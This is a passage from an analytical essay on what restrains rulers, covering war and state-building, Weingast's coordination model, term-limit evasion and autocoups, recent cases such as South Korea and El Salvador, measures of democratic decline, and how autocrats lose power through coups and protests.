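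The French results are the most useful for judging whether competition was enough. The correlation between the growth of French cities and that of their neighbours was 0.10 before the Estates General, the national parliament, began to meet. It rose to 0.33 while the Estates controlled taxes and fell to 0.07 after they lost that power. France had plenty of rivals after 1500, but this did not prevent absolute monarchy or preserve the earlier gains.

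Competition between rulers also failed to protect most French Protestants. Louis XIV withdrew their right to worship in 1685 and forbade them to leave. Perhaps 200,000 escaped anyway, and the ruler of Brandenburg, who wanted skilled settlers, offered them land and tax relief. The refugees were better off because Europe had many rulers. But most French Protestants stayed, and Louis went on persecuting them despite the loss of so many useful subjects.

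### What war rewards

Europe's rulers competed mainly by fighting, and Charles Tilly thought this made them resemble gangsters. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985), he argues that governments often do the same, since they frequently cause the wars from which they protect their subjects.

In Tilly's account of how war built states, a king who wants to defeat his neighbours needs money, so he borrows from merchants and taxes his people. He needs officials to collect the taxes, and local lords have armies that could resist them, so he destroys the lords' castles and bans private armies. He can then tax more heavily and fight larger wars. Tilly illustrates the king's profit with an example from the historian Frederic Lane. If protecting his subjects and keeping them obedient costs 50 units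 and he can collect 75, he keeps 25. A king wants to maximize this surplus, whereas a government that belonged to its citizens would try to minimize it.

Tilly also says that popular resistance forced rulers to accept limits on their actions. He admits that the essay offers "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name," so it is better read as an explanation to test than as proof.

Russia's history shows that military defeat can push rulers in opposite directions. After Sweden defeated him at Narva in 1700, Peter the Great conscripted peasants for life, raised taxes, forced labourers to build his new capital and left serfs more firmly under their lords' control. These measures worked, and he crushed the Swedish army at Poltava in 1709. Alexander II, by contrast, abolished serfdom five years after Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856. He also feared peasant revolts, and historians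 disagree about how much the defeat mattered. But Peter had needed only men and money, which he could get by force. By Alexander's time, military strength depended more on railways, factories and trained reserves, which were hard to build in a country of serfs.

Poland restrained its king so tightly that it could not defend itself against its neighbours. Its parliament required unanimous consent, so a single noble could block the taxes needed for a proper army. Russia, Prussia and Austria, all absolute monarchies, took large parts of the country in 1772. In 1791 the Poles adopted a constitution that abolished the single-member veto. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the three powers had divided up the rest of the country. The nobles' freedom had done little for Polish serfs, but the three powers did not win by governing better.

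War between states protects ordinary people only if rulers gain more military strength by treating them well than by exploiting them. Even then, an arms race may waste much of the benefit. Suppose two kings each spend 10 units on soldiers. One raises his spending to 30 to gain an advantage, and the other matches him. Neither is safer, but each king's subjects now pay 20 more. A king who refuses to match his rival's spending may lose his country, however well he governs it.

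### Rivals inside one state

The lords whom kings wanted to disarm had sometimes protected people from the crown, but they were also dangerous to everyone else. Tilly writes that before the seventeenth century, regencies for child kings reliably produced civil wars in Europe. Another such war, called the Fronde, began in France in 1648, when Louis XIV was nine. Judges in Paris resisted the government's demands for money, and great nobles raised armies against its chief minister. The nobles kept changing sides, and none could rule alone or trust the others. Soldiers plundered the countryside for five years, and afterward many people were relieved to have a strong king. When the next child inherited the throne, in 1715, the nobles no longer had armies to start a war with.

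The political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war helps explain why evenly matched rivals sometimes fight instead of sharing power. Suppose two factions could share offices worth 100, and a civil war would destroy 20 and leave the winner with 80. If both know they have an equal chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to each, so both do better by taking 50. But if each believes it has a 70 percent chance, war seems to be worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to each, and no division of the 100 can give both that much.

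Even factions that agree about their chances of winning may fight if either could take the other's share later. A bargain lasts when each side keeps enough strength to punish the other for breaking it, or when they find a rule and both can easily check whether it is being followed.

Colombia's two main parties, the Liberals and the Conservatives, agreed on such a rule after years of a conflict between them that killed about 200,000 people. The murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 had made the conflict worse. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla took over in a coup in 1953, at first with support from much of both parties, but then tried to stay in power. Neither party could expect to dominate the country any longer, and both wanted him gone, so their leaders made a pact. He fell in 1957. From 1958 to 1974 the parties took turns holding the presidency and divided other government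 posts equally, whatever the voters wanted.

The arrangement largely ended the war between the parties, which greatly benefited the villagers, who had suffered most of the deaths. It did less to protect Colombians from the two parties together. Other parties could not openly compete for a share of power, and left-wing guerrilla groups that formed in the 1960s fought the state for decades. Deadlock among elites protects outsiders only when the rivals need the outsiders' help, or when the rivals' limits on one another also cover everyone else. If each faction can instead send outsiders' sons to fight, the outsiders may prefer a single ruler.

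### What the rivals compete for

Rulers have the most reason to govern well when they compete for people who can choose between them, as Brandenburg did for skilled refugees. When they compete for land or minerals, the winner may see the inhabitants as an obstacle, or as people it can force to work. Rivals who see that force is profitable copy it, so competition does not correct the abuse.

In 1885 the European powers accepted King Leopold II of Belgium as ruler of the Congo, partly because each preferred him to one of its rivals. His agents made villagers collect wild rubber, took their wives hostage and killed people who resisted. Thousands fled across the river to the French colony. The French government could have competed for these subjects by treating them better, but it had noticed Leopold's profits. In 1899 it divided much of its colony among private companies, which were soon using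 hostages and forced labour too.

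## When do constitutions, courts and elections bind a ruler?

In 1885, the powers that let Leopold have the Congo signed a treaty in Berlin that required every government with territory in the region to protect the inhabitants and improve their living conditions. Leopold also accepted the treaty. But the villagers had no court where they could enforce it against him, and for two decades no government that had signed it made him obey.

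A constitution restrains a ruler only if judges, soldiers, officials or voters act on it, and each of them runs a risk by acting alone. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and of the press, but Stalin's police shot hundreds of thousands of people over the next two years. According to PolicyEd, Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast cite research showing that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years.

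### Two groups and a ruler

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats restraining a ruler as a coordination problem. Citizens can restrain him if enough of them resist together, but he seldom harms them all at once. A simple version of the argument has two groups, farmers and traders. Each year the ruler can take 3 units from one group, chosen by a coin toss. Each group loses 1 unit by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups take part.

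Suppose he picks the farmers. They would spend 1 to save 3 if the traders joined them. The traders lose nothing this year, so they would be spending 1 for no immediate benefit. Their only reason to help is to avoid losses in later years. If they stay at home, the two groups stop helping each other and the ruler takes 3 from somebody every year. The traders will be the victims half the time and lose 1.5 a year on average. If they join, he learns that taking anything is pointless and stops.

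Let δ be the weight the traders give to next year compared with this year. A loss of 1.5 in every future year is then worth 1.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 1.5 × δ/(1 − δ), so joining is worthwhile if:

1 ≤ 1.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.4

Traders who care about next year at least 40 percent as much as this year will defend the farmers. The ruler can make this less likely by sharing what he takes. If he gives the traders 1 unit of the spoils, joining costs them 2, because they pay for the resistance and lose the gift. The future also looks less bad, since in half the years they will lose 3 and in the other half they will gain 1, an average loss of only 1. The condition becomes:

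2 ≤ 1 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 2/3

The ruler keeps 2 units instead of 3, but he can now get away with robbing people who are a good deal more patient.

Restraining the ruler takes patience, and each group must also expect the other to resist. If the farmers think the traders won't resist, they save their 1 unit by not resisting either, and the traders have no reason to resist alone. The same two groups can therefore live under a restrained ruler or a predatory one, depending on what they expect of each other. Suppose δ is 0.5, so restraining the ruler is worth 1.5 units to the traders, and they think the farmers will resist with probability p. The traders should resist only if 1.5p is at least 1, which means they must think the farmers are at least two-thirds likely to resist.

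A constitution can supply that confidence by setting a limit that both groups recognise. The farmers and traders may disagree about what a fair tax is, and a ruler can exploit the disagreement by taking something that only the farmers consider theirs. They are less likely to disagree about whether parliament voted for the tax. When everyone can check whether a rule has been broken, each group knows when the other is likely to act. A court can do the same when the facts are less obvious, by announcing publicly that the ruler has broken the law. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) also connects legal order with coordination. Weingast calls limits self-enforcing when it is in the ruler's own interest to respect them, as it is once he expects the groups to resist together.

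This leaves open why a ruler would help create such a limit. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson argues that he may need it to gain power. A rebel leader promises estates to the captains who fight for him, but once he has won, he can save money by cheating them one at a time. Captains who foresee this will not fight hard, if they fight at all. The leader can recruit more of them if he gathers them in a court where they learn how he treats each one and could together bring him down. He accepts this risk because the captains would otherwise have little reason to trust his promises. The ruler who splits up his committee and expels its members one by one is dismantling the same safeguard once he no longer needs to recruit.

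### England after 1688

Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked his opponents, the Whigs, by cancelling the charters of towns where they were strong. Most of their rivals, the Tories, supported the king. His brother James II, who succeeded him in 1685, then turned on the Tories as well. He dismissed many from local office and claimed he could suspend Parliament's laws. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited the Dutch ruler William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could not do without Parliament's consent, such as suspending laws, raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime. An act of 1701 stopped kings from dismissing judges at will.

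Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the limits placed on the English crown after 1688 made it more trustworthy to lenders. Earlier kings had forced rich subjects to lend to them and had sometimes failed to repay. After 1688, a king who wanted to default needed the consent of a Parliament that included many of his creditors' friends. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to about 3 percent in the 1730s.

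The timing fits less well than these figures suggest. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution and moved mainly with wars. Gregory Clark found no sign in the returns on private land and loans that the revolution made property safer, which suggests property was already fairly secure. William had also landed with an army of some 15,000 men, so agreement between the parties was not the only thing that drove James out. The revolution plainly helped Parliament control the king's money, but it is weaker evidence that a constitutional settlement quickly made a whole economy safer.

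The settlement also protected only the people who could use it. Few Englishmen could vote for Parliament, and no one could stop Parliament from harming people it did not represent. In 1698 Parliament opened the African slave trade, until then a royal company's legal monopoly, to any English merchant who paid a duty.

### What elections add

Weingast's groups have to make sacrifices and take risks to resist the ruler. An election makes resistance easier and safer, because a voter who wants to remove a bad official only has to mark a secret ballot. Fukuyama (2014), in *What Is Political Development?*, argues that such procedures matter even under a well-meaning ruler, since an unconstrained ruler can't usually be trusted to remain well-meaning. He adds that good procedures do not always produce good results.

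Brazil is an unusually good place to test whether officials behave better when they have to face voters. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so only those in their first term can run for re-election. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audits in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) and found that mayors who could run again stole or misused 27 percent less money than those who could not.

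Second-term mayors also have more experience and have already won twice, so Ferraz and Finan compared them separately with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election and with mayors who had held office before. The gap remained. It was larger where courts were less likely to punish a corrupt mayor, which suggests that elections partly make up for weak courts.

Voters can punish corruption only if they know about it. In an earlier study, Ferraz and Finan compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with those whose audits came out after it. Publishing evidence of corruption hurt a mayor's chances of re-election, especially in towns with a local radio station. With Eric Avis, they later found that an audit reduced corruption in the following years by about 8 percent, which they attributed mostly to fear of legal action rather than fear of voters.

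The results for Brazilian mayors and for Italian mayors, whose towns got worse deals the longer they stayed, seem to conflict, but both can be true. The prospect of another election gives a mayor a reason to behave, while each extra term gives him more time to find partners for collusion. A term limit keeps the collusion from growing but removes that reason to behave in his last term. For a mayor whom a higher government audits, a term limit may well do more harm than good. A national ruler, however, can use an extra term to take over the courts and the electoral commission, after which the next election may not threaten him.

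### Getting round a term limit

Latin American constitutions have long treated a president's time in office as the main danger. Simón Bolívar warned in 1819 against letting one citizen stay in power for long, though by 1826 he was recommending a president for life who would choose his own successor. A term limit is about as clear a rule as a constitution can set, because it is much easier to tell whether a president's term has ended than whether he has undermined the courts.

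Presidents seem to understand how clear a term limit is. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues studied 234 presidents since 2000. At least a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay, and none of them openly ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it. Some replaced it and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, others asked a court to reinterpret it, and others installed a loyal stand-in as president. These methods make the limit less clear, because a supporter who would object to a president with no legal right to office can tell himself that this one has a court ruling.

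About a third of the attempts to evade term limits failed. Courts blocked few attempts and approved many, so Versteeg and colleagues put more trust in broad public resistance. In 2010, however, Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe.

Courts seem to resist mainly when the president is already losing support. In 1990 Carlos Menem of Argentina enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine and filled it with his allies. Yet *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) reports that in 1999 the court unanimously rejected his claim that his first term should not count toward the term limit. By then a powerful rival in his own party wanted the presidency, and the opposition had won the last congressional elections. In 2009, judges loyal to President Daniel Ortega, who has governed Nicaragua since 2007, allowed him to stand again, and in 2014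 the legislature abolished term limits.

An attempt to extend one's own power illegally while in office is called an autocoup or self-coup. Zhu's doctoral thesis at the University of Essex counts only attempts to stay beyond the original term. It lists 83 of them between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded:

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 |
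| Declaring the leader president for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying or cancelling elections | 8 | 8 |
| Refusing to accept defeat | 3 | 0 |
| Other methods | 18 | 13 |

The 77 percent success rate compares with about 50 percent for ordinary coups. An incumbent already commands the officials he needs, and he can move slowly and legally enough to avoid provoking everyone at once. The most blatant methods in the table never failed, but this does not make them safe, because, as Zhu argues, the leaders who use them already control the courts, the legislature and the police. A president who has just lost an election has shown that he lacks that control. The figures for refusing defeat are uncertain, because the thesis elsewhere gives them as one success in four.

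Any such count depends heavily on how an autocoup is defined. An earlier draft by Zhu had 110 attempts and 87 successes. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, includes only sudden and illegal seizures of power, whether or not the leader was trying to prolong his term, and finds 147 between 1950 and 2022. Chin and Wright, in *What is a self-coup?*, consider only elected leaders. The Asia Times version of their article counts 46 cases since 1945 and leaves out leaders who changed a term limit with the approval of the legislature and the courts. Zhu includes many such leaders, even Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who had the constitution amended to allow one re-election, served his second term and left. A high success rate is less alarming if some of the successes are cases like Cardoso's.

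The thesis is more convincing about what follows an autocoup. Countries' democracy scores fell and were still lower two years later. Presidential democracies and autocracies where rule had become personal were the most prone to autocoups. Of the 30 attempts in democracies, 29 occurred under a presidential system.

### Seoul and San Salvador

On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, claiming a threat from "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, where opposition parties held most of the seats. Soldiers and police surrounded the assembly building. Members climbed the fences to get in, their staff piled furniture against the doors, and crowds outside stood in the way of military vehicles.

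South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to demand it, and nobody voted against. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had received an order to drag members out of the chamber and had not carried it out. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

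Removing him took longer. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the opposition had 192. A first attempt failed on 7 December because almost all of Yoon's party walked out. A week later, after large protests, enough of its members changed their minds for a second motion to pass with 204 votes. In April 2025 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court, including one he had chosen himself, voted to remove him.

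The members from Yoon's party were in the traders' position. Martial law threatened the opposition far more than it threatened them, and resisting meant breaking with their own president. The rule for lifting martial law helped them because it was simple and required only a majority vote, not a judgment about whether Yoon's fears were reasonable. It also helped that the soldiers hesitated long enough for the vote to happen, which no constitution can guarantee.

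President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador took longer and met much less resistance. In February 2021 his party won two thirds of the seats in the Legislative Assembly. On its first day, 1 May, the new Assembly dismissed and replaced the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court. In September the new judges ruled that Bukele could stand for a second consecutive term, although several articles of the constitution forbade it. He won easily in 2024. In 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits.

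*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) compares the speed of El Salvador's decline between 2019 and 2021 with the effect of a military coup. Yet each step after the dismissals had the approval of the body that was supposed to give it. The court lost its members before it had anything to decide, and only the Assembly could have protected them.

Most Salvadorans supported Bukele. Gangs had terrorised the country for decades, and the official murder rate fell dramatically after he declared a state of emergency in 2022 and the police arrested more than 80,000 people, many without good evidence. A citizen who expected safer streets and did not expect the police to arrest her family had little reason to object. In the model, both groups are equally likely to be the next victim. If the traders instead expect to be victims only one year in ten, their average future loss is 0.3 a year,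 and they will help the farmers only if:

1 ≤ 0.3 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.77

Elections cannot protect a minority from a ruler the majority wants, and a popular ruler can use the majority's votes to dismantle the courts that might have protected the minority. The majority may regret this later, since the same courts would have protected them too.

### Is democracy declining?

The *Democracy Report 2026*, from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, draws on thousands of experts' ratings of countries' elections, courts, legislatures and freedoms. It classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies, and only 7 percent in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also effectively limit the government. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005,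 and 18 were becoming more democratic, down from 27.

The size of the decline depends on how one weights countries in the average. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1. If every country counts equally, the average has fallen by 10 percent from its peak of 0.41 in 2012, to about its 1995 level. If countries count in proportion to their population, the average has fallen by 30 percent from its peak of 0.39 in 2003, to about its 1978 level. India has a large effect on the population-weighted average, but counts the same as Timor-Leste in the unweighted one.

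The United States' democracy score fell by 24 percent in a single year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to the San Francisco Bay Times' *Democracy Under Trump Administration Is Deteriorating at Unprecedented Rate, New Report Finds* (2026). Nord and colleagues report that the score for the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while the scores for elections hardly changed.

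Governments that become more autocratic tend to attack the press more often than the legislature. Censorship increased in 32 of the 44 countries and repression of civic organisations in 30, while the legislature became less able to investigate the government in 20. Weingast's model gives a reason for this. Farmers learn from newspapers and civic groups that the traders are angry too, so silencing these sources can prevent resistance before a ruler changes or breaks any constitutional rule.

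Other organisations also find a decline. El Periódico's *La democracia retrocede en el mundo* (2026) reports that the Bertelsmann Foundation's 2026 index classifies 56 percent of 137 countries as autocracies, the highest share since the index began in 2006. The index leaves out most long-established rich democracies, so that share is not an estimate for the whole world. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) describes both stagnation and decline, with losses in the credibility of elections, the effectiveness of legislatures, press freedom and access to justice.

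All these conclusions rely heavily on judgment. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that need less interpretation: how often ruling parties lose elections and by how much, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are in prison or have been killed. They found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic and now give lower scores for the same conduct, perhaps because the media write so much about threats to democracy.

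Researchers connected with V-Dem replied that they had tested for growing pessimism and found little evidence of it. They also argued that simple counts miss the methods modern rulers prefer. A government can ruin a newspaper without imprisoning any journalists by persuading a friendly businessman to buy it.

Little and Meng's criticism is strongest against claims about the average country, where V-Dem itself finds a fairly small drop that a slight change in experts' standards could partly explain. It is much less plausible for El Salvador or Hungary, where the laws that weakened the courts are public. It also predates the events of 2025. The decline in several large countries is real, but the worldwide figures are too uncertain to support precise claims such as a return to 1978. According to Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, who edited the V-Dem report, observes that today's decline is much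 slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

### Countries that turned back

Democratic decline is often temporary. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) examines every period since 1900 in which a country became substantially less democratic. In 52 percent of cases, and in 73 percent of those from the last thirty years, the country began to recover during the decline or within five years of its end. About 90 percent of the countries that made this "U-turn" regained or exceeded their earlier level of democracy.

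Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr replied in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that most of the recent recoveries were short-lived. The *Democracy Report 2026* has examples that support them. It calls Tunisia's improvement a "technical" U-turn. President Kais Saïed suspended parliament in 2021 and later held elections, which raised the country's score even though most parties boycotted them. Zambia, which began to recover in 2021, is declining again. The report also describes 14 countries that had recently become democracies and then declined. Only four of them are still democracies.

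Recovery is easier while voters can still remove the ruler. Of the ten U-turns now under way, five began before democracy had broken down. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 election. The electoral authorities confirmed the result within hours, and politicians from many parties quickly recognised it. His supporters stormed the main government buildings in January 2023, but the army did not join them, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. El Periódico reports that the Bertelsmann Foundation also credits protests with slowing the decline in Brazil and Poland, though it considers the long-term results uncertain.

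Poland shows why voting out a government may not be enough to undo its changes to the courts. The Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023 and gave politicians much more control over the choice of judges. A coalition led by Donald Tusk defeated it in October 2023 and promised to restore independent courts. But President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, blocked the main reforms, and more than two thousand judges appointed under the disputed system were still deciding cases. Removing them all without proper hearings would repeat the conduct the coalition had campaigned against and give later governments an excuse to do the same, but if they stayed, many Poles would continue to doubt whether their courts' rulings were lawful.

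## How do autocrats lose power, and what follows?

Polish voters could at least remove the government that had changed their courts. An autocrat's subjects have no such vote, so he usually rules until he dies, steps down or somebody forces him out. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 autocrats who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways their constitutions did not provide for. The count leaves out natural deaths, hereditary successions, elections and votes by a ruling body. According to McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, about two thirds of all the autocrats in Svolik's data lost power unconstitutionally. Svolik could establish the cause for 303 of them:

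| How the autocrat lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power removed him | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are members of the ruler's own circle, government or security forces. Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, even when no soldiers took part, as when Khrushchev's colleagues replaced him with Brezhnev in 1964. Insiders were also the main danger to rulers who had lasted at least a year, so inexperience doesn't explain the pattern. Insiders removed a little under half of all autocrats in the period (0.68 × 2/3 ≈ 0.45).

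Another dataset, which Zhu cites, contains 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024, including those of elected leaders. Coups became rarer after the Cold War but returned to West and Central Africa in the 2020s. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025, after weeks of protests, and in Guinea-Bissau the following month, just before officials were due to announce presidential election results.

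Some of the earlier decline in coups may have come from officers pressing leaders to resign instead of openly overthrowing them. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean point out in *Going, going, gone?* that coup leaders now risk foreign sanctions and therefore prefer a resignation. When the army moved against Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe in 2017, a general said on television that it was not a military takeover. The officers offered him a safe retirement if he resigned and threatened him with impeachment if he didn't.

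### Why insiders are the main threat

A few officers are better placed than a crowd to overthrow a ruler, because they can plot in private and already have weapons and access to him. Svolik adds that an autocrat's allies have no court that could make him keep his promises to them. If he promises to share appointments and then makes them all himself, they can deter him only by threatening to replace him. Allies may therefore stage a coup to enforce a bargain, as well as to satisfy a general's ambition.

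The threat of rebellion doesn't always restrain a ruler, because his allies can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed. They may let him take power in small steps, as Stalin's colleagues did, until they can no longer stop him. Svolik calls a ruler a "contested autocrat" while his allies can still threaten him, and an "established autocrat" once they can't. Established autocrats seldom fall to insiders. A foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule, an uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's, and Stalin died of a stroke.

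Few rulers get that far. McGovern reports that the median autocrat in Svolik's data ruled for three and a half years. If every ruler had faced the same risk of losing power every year, half would have gone after 3.5 years, half of the rest after another 3.5, and so on:

share still ruling after 20 years = 0.5^(20/3.5) ≈ 0.02

The actual share is about 10 percent, so rulers who survive the early years must face a lower risk than newcomers do. They may have made themselves safer. Weak rulers also fall early, leaving stronger ones in power even if nobody's position improves with time.

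A ruler can guard against his allies by making them unwilling or unable to remove him. He can make them less willing by paying them, or by having a committee that meets regularly under fixed rules. Like the court where Myerson's captains could watch their leader, such a committee lets allies catch a cheating ruler early. It also makes them less likely to rebel over a false rumour. Svolik thinks such bodies helped stabilise the Chinese leadership after Deng Xiaoping's reforms.

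McGovern argues that the longest-lasting dictators more often choose to make their allies powerless. A ruler who purges his allies loses some capable supporters, but he gains if his potential rivals lose more power than he does. The survivors also no longer know whom they can trust to join a plot. But a purge angers them, so McGovern expects the risk of a coup to rise at first and fall only later, if the ruler is still in power.

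Many rulers also create a second armed force to watch the first, as Saddam did with his Republican Guard. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers with such forces, but that setting up a new one made coup attempts more likely in the short run, probably because regular officers resented it. Ordinary people may suffer too, since rulers can also order these forces to shoot demonstrators.

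Defences against insiders may leave a ruler exposed to everyone else. Svolik describes how Hafez al-Assad of Syria spent his last years removing men who might challenge his son Bashar. No insider overthrew Bashar in his 24 years in power. But when rebels advanced on Damascus in December 2024, his soldiers barely fought, and he fled to Russia.

### When the ruler falls but the regime does not

Egyptian extremists killed President Anwar Sadat in 1981 to end his secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, replaced him, and the regime lasted another thirty years. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime by its basic rules, written or unwritten, about which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. Under this definition, the shah of Iran and the clerics who overthrew him in 1979 led different regimes, although Iran was an autocracy throughout.

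Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. On average, a regime lasted about twice as long as a single dictator. Only about 45 percent of changes of leader ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. The share of leadership changes that brought democracy was therefore less than:

0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225

Foreign intervention may also leave a regime in place. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

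Democracy followed in fewer than one case in five when a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion ended an autocratic regime, but in nearly three quarters of cases when the regime lost an election or its own leaders changed the rules. Geddes and colleagues warn that this difference does not prove that force prevents democracy. A ruling party that agrees to hold a fair election may already face a well-organised opposition that is able to govern, while rebels may take up arms because the ruler has destroyed every party they could have joined.

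Regimes where rule has become personal, which Geddes and colleagues call personalist, leave especially poor conditions for democracy. Opponents used force to end more than 80 percent of these regimes. They were also the least likely to give way to democracy, though the share that did rose to about half after the Cold War. Geddes and colleagues cannot tell whether personalist rulers ruin the institutions that democracy needs or come to power where those institutions were already weak.

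### Can a coup bring democracy?

In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years. They wanted to end the country's colonial wars and did not set out to create a democracy. Many people feared that the communists among them would set up a new dictatorship. But huge crowds celebrated the coup, large anti-communist demonstrations the following year strengthened the moderate officers, and Portugal became a democracy.

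Some researchers have concluded that coups against autocrats help democracy, while others have found that they mostly lead to new autocracies and more repression. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, try to explain the disagreement by looking at whether people were also protesting. They studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2019 and measured democracy on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Scores changed in 25 percent of the observations from the year of a coup attempt and the two years after it, compared with 6 percent of the others. They rose about as often as they fell.

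Mass nonviolent campaigns made the difference. Among countries that were not democracies, Dahl and Gleditsch estimate that a coup attempt without such a campaign lowered the score by 0.58 points in the first year, while a campaign without a coup raised it by 1.08. When the two coincided, the score rose by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the combination added another 1.63 points:

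−0.58 + 1.08 + 1.63 = 2.13

An officer who seizes power without crowds in the streets mainly has to worry about other officers, whom he can purge or pay. If a hundred thousand people are already protesting, he can't be sure that his troops will shoot, and promising an election may gain him supporters whom his rivals lack. This explanation is plausible, but protests may also be more likely in countries that were already close to democracy. Only 13 percent of coup attempts happened in the same calendar year as a mass campaign, so most took place without that pressure.

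On average, failed attempts without protests had no clear effect on the score, while successful ones lowered it by about one point. Some cases were far worse than the average. After a failed coup in Equatorial Guinea in 1969, President Francisco Macías Nguema suspended the constitution and began a wave of repression.

Democracy that follows a coup often doesn't last. Dahl and Gleditsch cite Michael Miller's finding that half of the democratic transitions after coups failed within ten years. In Sudan, months of protests led the army to remove President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, and the generals agreed to share power with civilians until an election. The generals took full control again in October 2021, and in April 2023 the army went to war with a rival force that Bashir had built up partly to protect himself.

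### Protest without arms

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them aimed at overthrowing a government or ending foreign rule. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. A country had a 57 percent chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, compared with less than 6 percent after a successful violent one.

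Nonviolent campaigns have since become much less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of those since 2010 had succeeded. Recent campaigns were smaller at their peak, relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, and faced governments that had learned from earlier uprisings. Violent campaigns had also become less successful, and only about 8 percent had succeeded in the same period.

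"Success" is hard to define, since a movement may bring down a ruler and get a worse one, as many Iranian democrats did in 1979. Gleditsch and colleagues instead asked only whether the leader lost office, using data on leaders from 1945 to 2006. After they took account of other influences, such as the economy and term limits, their model gave a coefficient of 0.799 for nonviolent campaigns and 0.401 for violent ones. In this kind of model, raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the relative risk:

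nonviolent campaign: e^0.799 ≈ 2.2

violent campaign: e^0.401 ≈ 1.5

A leader facing a nonviolent campaign was about 2.2 times as likely to lose office as one facing none. The difference between the two kinds of campaign was similar when the researchers left out democracies.

Gleditsch and colleagues do not think nonviolence itself explains all of this. The median nonviolent campaign had about 100,000 participants, while the median rebel force had 4,000. A movement that can fill the capital has good reason to march and strike there, where the government collects most of its revenue. A small ethnic minority in distant mountains can't do that, and may take up arms because it has no better option. Giving up its weapons would not necessarily make it more effective.

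Protests can bring down an autocrat and still gain his subjects very little, as they did in Burma. Ne Win had outlasted many armed rebellions in the borderlands, but he resigned in July 1988 as demonstrations spread through the cities. The army killed many of the protesters and took direct control in September.

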